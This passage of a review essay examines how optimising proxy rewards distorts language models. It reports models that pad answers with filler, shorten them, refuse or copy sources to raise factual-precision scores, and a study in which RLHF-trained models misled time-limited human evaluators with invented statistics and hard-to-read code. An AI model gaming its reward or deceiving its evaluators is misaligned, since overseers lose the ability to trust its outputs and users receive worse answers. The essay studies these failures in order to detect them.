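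Wang and Huang propose computing the index before deployment to predict which properties will suffer. The index is useful for comparing properties, but a checked property with an index below 1 can still receive too much effort, although Wang and Huang state that it receives too little. In the case above, if the evaluation gave the checked property half its true weight (r₁ = 0.5) and λ were 0.5, its index would be 0.75. It would still receive 69 of the 100 units, more than the ideal 50, because the unchecked property's index would be even lower.

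They also argue that one overall score does not solve the problem, since it compresses every property into a single number. But in their own model, the agent would divide its effort evenly if a single score rewarded both properties in proportion to their true value. The agent's effort depends on which properties affect the score and by how much, and a score can reflect many properties without reporting each one separately.

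Their warning about models that use tools is more convincing. Each tool adds at least one property to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. For example, an evaluator may need to check whether the model passed a search result correctly into a calculation. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 properties, and checking each tool separately covers only 10 of them. With 100 tools, it covers 100 of 5,050. Many of these interactions may not matter much, in which case the low coverage overstates the risk, but the number of unchecked properties still grows quickly as tools are added.

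### When a narrow check does little harm

These results all depend on assumptions that a developer can examine for a particular check.

**The resources may not be fixed.** If a model is not yet using its abilities well, training can improve checked properties without taking resources from the others. Correcting a wrong dose in an answer about ibuprofen takes no space away from the kidney warning. In the two-property case, suppose the model initially used only 50 units of effort well and divided them evenly, for a total value of 10. If training lets it use all 100 units well but puts 80 into the checked property and 20 into the unchecked one, total value rises to 13.4, while the unchecked property's contribution falls only from 5 to 4.5. Wang and Huang's proposition still holds, because it compares the outcome with the ideal division, not with the model before training.

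**Properties may improve together.** A model that reads its sources more carefully may become both more accurate and more relevant. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unchecked property can benefit from effort on a related one, which reduces the distortion. In the two-property case, if each unit of effort on the checked property also counts as half a unit on the unchecked one, the best choice is to put all 100 units into the checked property, so rewarding it alone loses no value. If each unit counts as only a tenth, the same choice gives a value of 13.2, while the best possible value is 14.5. A developer therefore needs to know whether the two properties improve together when the model changes, which a correlation across existing answers does not establish.

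**The checked property may be the one that adds the most utility per unit of resource.** Neth gives a case with two attributes, x and y, where utility is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. Each unit of resource adds twice as much utility when spent on y as on x, so optimising a proxy that includes only y leads to the best possible state. Theorem 1 still applies and x ends at its minimum, which is also its optimal value in this case.

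**The optimisation may be light.** *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation, or equivalently a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table below assumes the starting model writes the worst answer 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5%.

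| Strength of optimisation (β) | Chance of the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, the model can raise its score further only by writing the worst answer. Scores and quality are positively correlated before training, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a correlation does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. A developer might nevertheless take the correlation as evidence that the reward model works.

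*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information the developer conveys about what they want, some proxy will improve on the current situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The result does not specify how much optimisation is safe with the proxy a developer has.

**The developer may revise the proxy.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. They recommend including the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and updating the choice as conditions change. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level sᵢ has sensitivity 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. When revenue and engagement are at 1 and diversity and well-being are at 7, the proxy should reward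 revenue and engagement. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the developer should stop. If training continues until revenue and engagement are at 6 and the other two are at 3.7, the developer should switch to rewarding diversity and well-being. In practice, the developer should check the properties that the last round of training made worse.

The guarantee requires that the agent never reduce an omitted attribute unless doing so helps the proxy, which is a demanding condition. Without it, an agent could destroy a great deal of value for a negligible gain before anyone intervened, and the only safe policy is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably built proxy rises only when utility rises.

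Neth objects that both remedies require measurements that developers lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. To update the proxy, a developer must know how much each attribute matters at each stage, including attributes that are hard to measure. Neth prefers a cruder rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things seem to be getting worse overall. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, though that can also be hard to tell because damage may appear late or have other causes. Under this rule, a developer training on a narrow check could have raters regularly compare a small sample of whole answers with those of the starting model.

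### What the theorems leave open about real models

Theorem 1 describes the end point of optimisation, but real training usually stops well before it. The theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict whether an unchecked property will deteriorate noticeably after a hundred training steps or a million. Real reward models also make errors on the property they are meant to measure, and the two main theoretical models do not include these errors. If a trained model's answers became less complete, this could look like the effect the theory predicts even if the real cause was that the reward model gave short answers higher scores.

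Quality can also stay flat while the proxy rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy built from surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Training did not produce the collapse that some of the theory describes. In Chen and colleagues' training on factual precision, by contrast, the model's win rate fell below parity.

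Whether strong optimisation helps or harms may depend on how often the proxy is badly wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the outcome depends on how common very large proxy errors are compared with very good outputs. As large errors become more common, further optimisation goes from useful to useless and then to harmful. The average error rate on ordinary answers reveals little about this, because optimisation selects for the rare answers that the proxy overrates most.

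Wang and Huang's λ is also hard to measure in a language model. They suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which makes sense for an employee who behaves differently when the manager leaves. A trained model receives no reward when it answers a user, but its behaviour still reflects the check because training changed its weights. So the comparison could show no difference in a model that the check had badly distorted. Comparing the unchecked properties before and after training would be more informative and would not require an estimate of λ.

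## What happens when models are trained on factual accuracy alone

Several research groups have trained language models to write more accurate long answers and then measured how this affected detail, relevance and overall quality. They used programs as fact-checkers because a training run produces thousands of answers that must be checked within seconds.

### How a program checks a long answer

Most automatic fact-checkers for long answers work in three steps:

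1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its factual precision is F/T and its detail level is F. VeriScore, a checker introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024), tries to extract only claims that evidence could settle, then searches the web to check them. Chen and colleagues cut its running time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running many of its steps at once on 32 graphics processors, which made it fast enough to use during reinforcement learning.

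The result depends partly on how the program splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) notes that splitting can add claims the answer never made or omit false claims it did make. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it, so VeriScore probably understates how accurate answers are. Precision also depends on the source of evidence, and fell by about twenty points when Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web.

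### What carries over to human raters

None of the experiments in this section trained a model on human verdicts, and in most of them a language model also judged overall quality. Some of the failures may come from mistakes a person would not make. For example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from one biography as if they were claims and marked them as supported.

Other failures come from asking only whether each claim is true, and would occur whether a person or a program did the checking. A rater who can only mark claims true or false has to pass a true claim about the wrong subject. The problem would be smaller if the instructions let raters mark claims as irrelevant, as FActScore's did, or if raters rejected such claims without being told to. But human verdicts usually reach the model through a reward model, which adds its own errors.

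### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues, at Meta, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They first had it imitate the most accurate of ten answers it had written to each of about 3,000 questions. Then they applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

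The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. For the third, the original model writes the reference answer and acts as the judge. Chen and colleagues call this term relevance, but the judge also considers the answer's general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

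The researchers trained versions of the model with different weights and tested them on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's to produce the win rate.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
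| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision made more true claims than the original model and fewer than half as many false ones, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. A developer who saw only the fact-checking results would have missed this preference.

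Adding a reward for detail improved the fact-checking results again but lowered the win rate. The number of unsupported claims did not fall, so the extra precision came from adding true claims. If an answer contains ten true claims and ten false ones, adding twenty true statements on any subject raises its precision from 50% to 75% without correcting any errors. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues call such claims filler.

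Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Two hypothetical answers to that question show how the reward applies here. The short answer makes six claims about Wildes, all supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference answer. The long answer makes 40 claims about immigration law, 38 of them supported, and the judge prefers the reference answer.

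| Reward | Short, relevant answer | Long, off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | **0.857** | 0.927 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 0.877 | 0.963 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 0.957 | 0.927 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.977 | 0.963 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 1.152 | 1.293 |

The short answer scores higher under exactly the two rewards that produced a win rate above 50% in the experiment. It scores lower under the precision reward, even though all its claims are supported, because adding 1 to the denominator lowers the score of a six-claim answer much more than that of a forty-claim one.

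The relevance term puts the short answer ahead only narrowly. If one of the short answer's six claims were unsupported, its score under precision and relevance would drop to 0.814, and the lecture on immigration law would score higher. The training algorithm compares the rewards of four answers to the same question, so a bonus of 0.1 mainly affects the ranking of answers with similar precision. The bonus was enough to restore the average win rate, although the rate stayed below 50% on one of the six sets of questions.

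The more accurate answers may not have been worse overall, despite their win rate of 43.5%. Chen and colleagues say that even the best language models struggle to judge whether a long answer is accurate, so GPT-4o may have given the model too little credit for making fewer errors. Someone who needs the right dose of a medicine might prefer an accurate answer with some padding. But adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points, so most of the gain in accuracy did not require worse answers.

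Training on answers of similar length does not prevent the damage either. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the more accurate of two of its own answers, using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Precision rose to 67.8% and the number of supported claims rose slightly, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent test of five methods for making models more accurate, including the one from Chen and colleagues. They trained the same Llama model with each method and used the same questions, checker and judge throughout. None of the methods significantly improved on the untrained model overall.

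Their result is a reason to rely less on the earlier findings, but it does not refute them. They ran Chen's method for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general questions, compared with the published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The reward hardly changed during those 400 steps, so the model may not have trained for long enough.

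FactAlign, one of the other methods, did better when Amatya and colleagues tested the model its developers had released. That model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than the model it started from. When they retrained a smaller model with the same method but left out the general preference data the developers had mixed in, its combined score for precision and detail fell. This fits Chen's finding that accuracy training works better alongside a broader signal. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a general preference reward to its accuracy rewards, along with a penalty for excessive length.

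In the reproduction, 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Chen's method contained filler. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, and the worst cases resemble the answer about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without the relevance term wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for precision, compared with an average of 0.36 for the same model's biographies. Asked about the singer Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the better-known Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

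The formula rewards changing the subject when the model knows nothing about a person. An invented biography scores badly because most of its claims are false. An honest refusal contains no claims, so its precision term is 0/(0 + 1) = 0, the same as for an answer that is entirely false. True statements about something else score well, and a relevance bonus of at most 0.1 is too small to offset that.

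However, the 36% figure is not evidence that training caused the filler. It was the lowest among the methods that gave long answers, and the highest was about 46%. The untrained model also wrote filler. On average, 1.4 of its 12.0 supported claims per biography were irrelevant, compared with 1.1 of 10.1 after training with Chen's method. On the general questions, the irrelevant share rose slightly after training, from 20% to 25%. These models normally write some filler, and it counts toward factual precision whether or not they were trained on that score.

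### Repairing the metric

One fix is to remove irrelevant claims before calculating precision. When Amatya and colleagues did this, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. The true drop is probably smaller, because when they checked the filtering by hand, they found that the language model doing it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

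Repetition needs a separate fix. *Core* (2024) points out that a model could get perfect precision on a biography of Joe Biden by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. It counts only core claims, so repeated or uninformative ones add nothing to the score. Amatya and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real answers, where VeriScore gave separate credit for saying that the same woman was "a community leader" and "an community leader".

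Missing information is harder to deal with, because nobody has a list of every fact a good answer should contain. Another checker, SAFE, instead gives an answer full marks for completeness once it has K supported claims, where the evaluator chooses K (*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, 2025). Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing which models were in the comparison could move the combined score for precision and completeness by more than 0.1 for identical answers, more than most of the training methods did. Chen and colleagues avoid this by reporting the number of supported claims directly. Neither approach measures whether the answer includes the fact the reader most needs.

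### Shorter answers and refusals

Besides adding filler, a model can raise its precision by saying less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer credit for accuracy only if every claim in it was supported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a five-claim answer passes 77% of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36% of the time. A model can therefore get this credit much more often by making fewer claims, even if it learns nothing new.

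Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting up to 0.2 from answers that contained little information, but this penalty is a weak deterrent. A bare answer that is certain to be accurate still scores 0.8, so a detailed answer does better on average only if the chance that all its claims are accurate is above 80%. If each uncertain claim has a 95% chance of being accurate, a detailed answer can include at most four of them and still do better.

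The two small models they trained did become more accurate, and their answers became shorter. The average number of claims that Qwen3-4B made fell from 16.6 to 8.0 on biographies and from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs. Combining these counts with the share of claims that were accurate shows what was lost:

- **Biographies:** false claims fell from 11.8 to 1.9 per answer, and true claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1.
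- **LongFact:** false claims fell from 2.3 to 0.4 per answer, and true claims fell from 20.3 to 14.3.

The shorter biographies were an improvement because most of what the model had previously written was false. On LongFact, where the model was already right 90% of the time, the shorter answers dropped about three true claims for every false one. The benefit of brevity depends on how accurate the model already was, so the same reward can improve answers to one kind of question and worsen answers to another.

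Some of the improvement in biographies came from refusals. The trained model declined about 30% of the questions, and Wang and colleagues counted each refusal as fully accurate because it contains no false claims. Refusals may therefore account for around two thirds of the 44% of biographies that passed. Declining is often right when the question is about an obscure person, but a pass rate that includes refusals does not show how many people got an answer.

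Wang and colleagues tested two other ways to keep answers informative. In one, a judge compared the answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This did not increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate answers. In the other, they rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model had. Answers became longer, but on all three benchmarks this method had the lowest accuracy of those they compared. They concluded that developers have to choose between concise answers with few errors and detailed answers with more errors.

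That trade-off may depend on how the model is trained. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also used an all-or-nothing reward and reports that answers kept their detail, while a model trained on VeriScore's graded score gave more superficial answers. This evidence comes from comparing example answers, so it is weaker than Wang's counts of claims.

Rewards can also favour refusals directly. KnowRL, another of the methods in the reproduction, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and +1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, attempting an answer scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Its developers reported that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues confirmed a similar rise with the released model, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the accuracy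 score excluded refusals, which rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

When a question calls for a long answer, an outright refusal also leaves out whatever the model did know. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) found that such refusals greatly lowered scores that count both helpfulness and accuracy.

### Copying from the source

A model that answers from supplied documents can also avoid errors by copying from them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions with passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. They also tried two common remedies, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

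| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Support reward | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| With drift penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| With copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

An empty sentence is one that the checker would accept based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that appeared in the response. This share fell in every trained version, while the support score rose.

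Chen's precision reward reduced the total number of claims per answer only from about 46 to 40, and the number of supported claims rose, whereas the support reward cut answers to a fifth of their length. One possible reason is that Chen's formula penalises very short answers, so a single supported claim scores only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while a single supported sentence received full marks under the support reward. The models and tasks also differed, so the formula may not be the whole explanation. Knowing only that a model is rewarded for accuracy, a developer cannot predict whether it will pad its answers or shorten them.

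Human verdicts would also reward copying. In an existing set of model answers, people had labelled 12.2% of the sentences in the models' own words as unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. Some users want exact quotations, but copying does not show that a model can explain a source accurately.

Pham and colleagues got better results by giving a sentence credit only if it was mostly in the model's own words, added information beyond the question, and was supported by the passages. The training algorithm also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers, so filler no longer earned credit for being part of a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the typical error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs of answers, human annotators preferred the new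 model's answer in 22 and the original model's in 12. A weakness remained because the reward did not account for when a model should refuse. The models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, although the judge preferred a refusal in those cases.

### Signs to look for

Precision rises in all of these failures, so a developer needs other measurements, taken on the same questions before and after training.

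- **Shrinking answers:** the number of supported claims per answer falls. Word counts are a poorer guide, because false claims take up words too.
- **Filler:** the number of supported claims rises but the number of unsupported ones does not fall. Since untrained models also write filler, the useful comparison is with the starting model's share of irrelevant claims.
- **Refusals:** accuracy on attempted questions rises while the number of correct answers across all questions falls.
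- **Copying:** a larger share of the answer consists of long runs of words taken directly from the source.
- **A falling win rate:** a judge who sees whole answers increasingly prefers the starting model's. This can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, but it does not identify the cause.

A steady win rate does not rule out the other problems. The judge in Wang's experiment seems to have favored the shorter answers, so a developer relying on its verdicts could have missed the loss of detail.

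## Choosing between one overall judgement and a list of separate ones

Judges who compared whole answers often marked a model down for the padding and evasion that had raised its factual accuracy score. An overall score can therefore capture problems that a separate accuracy score misses, but it reflects only what raters notice, so it doesn't fully replace separate questions.

### What goes into an overall score

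Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had two separate groups of people judge the same 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors in each text: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, off topic, factually wrong or self-contradictory, and whether it misrepresented the request, refused a reasonable one, or claimed to be or do something a chatbot cannot. The other group, who never saw this list, scored each text from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important.

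The researchers then used lasso regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no estimated effect, but they were the rarest, and lasso regression tends to set the effects of rare errors to zero. So the result does not show that people are indifferent to harmful answers.

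The low weight on factual errors could mean that people don't care about them or that they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that raters missed many. Raters looking for errors found factual ones in 4.3% of ordinary answers, whereas the researchers found them in 20.3% of a sample they checked carefully. These raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. People scoring overall quality had none and probably missed at least as many errors. Telling them that accuracy matters would not help much unless they also checked facts, which costs more. Hosking and colleagues paid 60p for a pair of texts checked for errors and 30p for a pair scored overall.

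Overall judgements sometimes reflect accuracy. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) looks at the explanations that models give for their answers and reports that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which explanation people preferred. The difference may arise because readers can often spot a mistake in an explanation by following it, but cannot spot a wrong fact in a product description without looking it up.

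Raters can also agree about the properties of two responses and still disagree about which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people said that response A was warmer and response B more direct, and six found A more persuasive (the seventh chose neither). Yet three preferred A overall and four preferred B. The separate answers show that the raters largely agreed about the responses and probably differed over what mattered, a disagreement that clearer definitions of warmth or directness would not resolve. A developer who saw only the 3–4 split might instead conclude that the raters were careless or the responses nearly identical.

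Even one person may not weigh the different aspects of quality the same way each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one preference dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that whichever aspect stands out at the moment may dominate the rating. It recommends asking the same people again later to see which ratings they would repeat.

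### Separate questions do not get fully separate answers

A list of criteria helps only if raters can judge each one separately. Their general impression of an answer often affects every score they give it, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines halo as correlation among a rater's separate scores beyond what real differences in quality explain.

Hosking and colleagues tested for this by taking a model's answer to one request and showing it to raters under a different request. The switch makes the answer irrelevant, but no more likely to contain false facts or contradict itself. The researchers explicitly instructed raters that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on both counts.

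Raters noticed the mismatches, scoring them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked them down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions. Their judgements of repetition, refusal and formatting stayed accurate, perhaps because a rater can check those at a glance. Factual errors take more work to find, and raters also agreed least about them (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

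In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five raters treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as almost the same thing, while four model judges kept them fairly separate. This is weak evidence about people in general, since the raters were the author, three family members and one other person.

One remedy is to ask about a single criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used this as its main method with model judges, citing research on halo effects that goes back to 1920. With human raters, a developer could also give each criterion to different people, so that no one's judgement of relevance can affect their judgement of accuracy. Each rater would still form a first impression of the answer, though. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained group of raters, and expect these to reduce the problem without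 removing it.

### Confident answers look more accurate

An assertive tone can mislead raters even when they are asked only about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then compared the factual errors raters reported with those the researchers found themselves.

| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
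|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors and the cautious answers the fewest, but the raters found the reverse. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, and they knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for a few disputed cases to explain.

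A third group of raters scored how assertive each answer was. Their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with other people's ratings of overall quality, and scores for complex language had a correlation of 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the correlation with assertiveness does not establish whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers come across as assertive. Either way, a model trained on overall scores could learn to sound more certain than it should.

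*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' expectations of a model also influence their ratings, more than its performance does. Replacing people with a model judge does not avoid such biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges favoured sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people favoured them about half the time.

### Training a model to win approval

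If raters trust confident answers, a model trained on their judgements might learn to persuade them instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models and 45 human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

Wen and colleagues trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They used two different reward models, one that predicted how people would judge such arguments and one that predicted general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. They trained a second model to write programs. They based its reward on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

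Evaluators then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

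The models' actual correctness barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were consistent and included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on tests, and its incorrect programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its layout was so clear that evaluators could easily find the mistake.

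These evaluators were asked only whether the output was correct, and they still made mistakes because they lacked the time or the means to check it properly.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast doubt on how far ordinary training would produce this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage the questions were about. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore could not reliably reward correct answers, but it could still reward arguments that sounded good.

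Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-preferences version with the full passage, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two versions. When they used the newer setup with the passage still cut short, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

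Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, since real raters often cannot read everything either. Chandna's team accepts that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but objects to treating this experiment as a measure of how strong the effect is. The human results still show that people with a few minutes to check accept many wrong answers from a persuasive model, but no longer show that training against a well-informed reward model would produce such a model.

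Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on user satisfaction in a simulated shop. When the assistant did not know whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it knew that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The customer could see only the price. Asking for overall satisfaction is risky whenever the person judging can't tell a true answer from a pleasing one.

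### The case for rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which someone scores an answer. For the question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, it might ask whether the answer mentions the risk to the kidneys, whether it asks which tablets the person takes, and whether it avoids telling them to stop taking those tablets. A judge marks each item as met or not. The usual score is coverage:

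coverage = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

An expert can write the list once, and judges can then check for things they would never have thought of, such as kidney damage. Separate scores also help a developer find weaknesses that an overall ranking does not show. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, rankings by individual attributes mostly matched the overall ranking, but GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the generally stronger GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy in one dataset.

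*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, April 2026) measured how much a rubric helps a verifier, a model that decides which of two answers is better. It used difficult pairs in which the wrong answer has the more appealing style, so a verifier that judges by style will tend to choose wrongly. For each pair, a small model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 graded their quality. The researchers kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

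| Rubric given to the verifier | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Poor | 49.3% | 39.6% |

A poor rubric reduced one verifier to the accuracy of guessing, which would be right half the time, and left the other below that. The benefit of a good rubric is probably overstated, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, so a rubric counted as "good" partly because it pointed to the right answer. The experiment did not include human raters, who might ignore an obviously silly criterion or might follow it as faithfully as the verifiers did.

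A verifier's accuracy also depends on which model writes the rubric. When Kawabata and Sugawara tested verifiers on four benchmarks, rubrics from a larger model raised Tulu3-8B's average accuracy from 55.0% to 70.4%, but rubrics Tulu3-8B wrote itself lowered its accuracy to 52.8%. Qwen3-8B, which was stronger without a rubric, improved from 74.7% to 78.4% with the larger model's rubrics and to 75.6% with its own.

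To fix this, they trained the verifier to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. To make the training examples, they generated 16 rubrics for each pair of answers and kept the one that pushed the verifier furthest towards the right choice and the one that pushed it furthest away. Together with a rubric writer trained on the same examples, this raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B. A developer can test a rubric for human raters in the same way, by checking whether raters given pairs with a known better answer choose that answer more often with the rubric than without it.

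The wording of the items also matters. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to verify a claim by asking a series of smaller questions about it. When they asked a model judge how relevant each question was, it scored nearly all of them about 0.9, including some that led to the wrong verdict. They got more useful scores by removing each question in turn and seeing whether the verdict changed. They also found that a checklist of five yes-or-no items was more robust than a score from 0 to 10 for judging whether a question dealt with only one point.

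### Turning several scores into one

A developer who wants to use separate scores to rank answers or train a model has to combine them, and the rule for combining them can decide which answer wins. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for clarity and 0.1 for completeness, while answer B scores 0.6 for all three. A wins if the developer averages the scores, but B wins if the developer compares each answer's lowest score.

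| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
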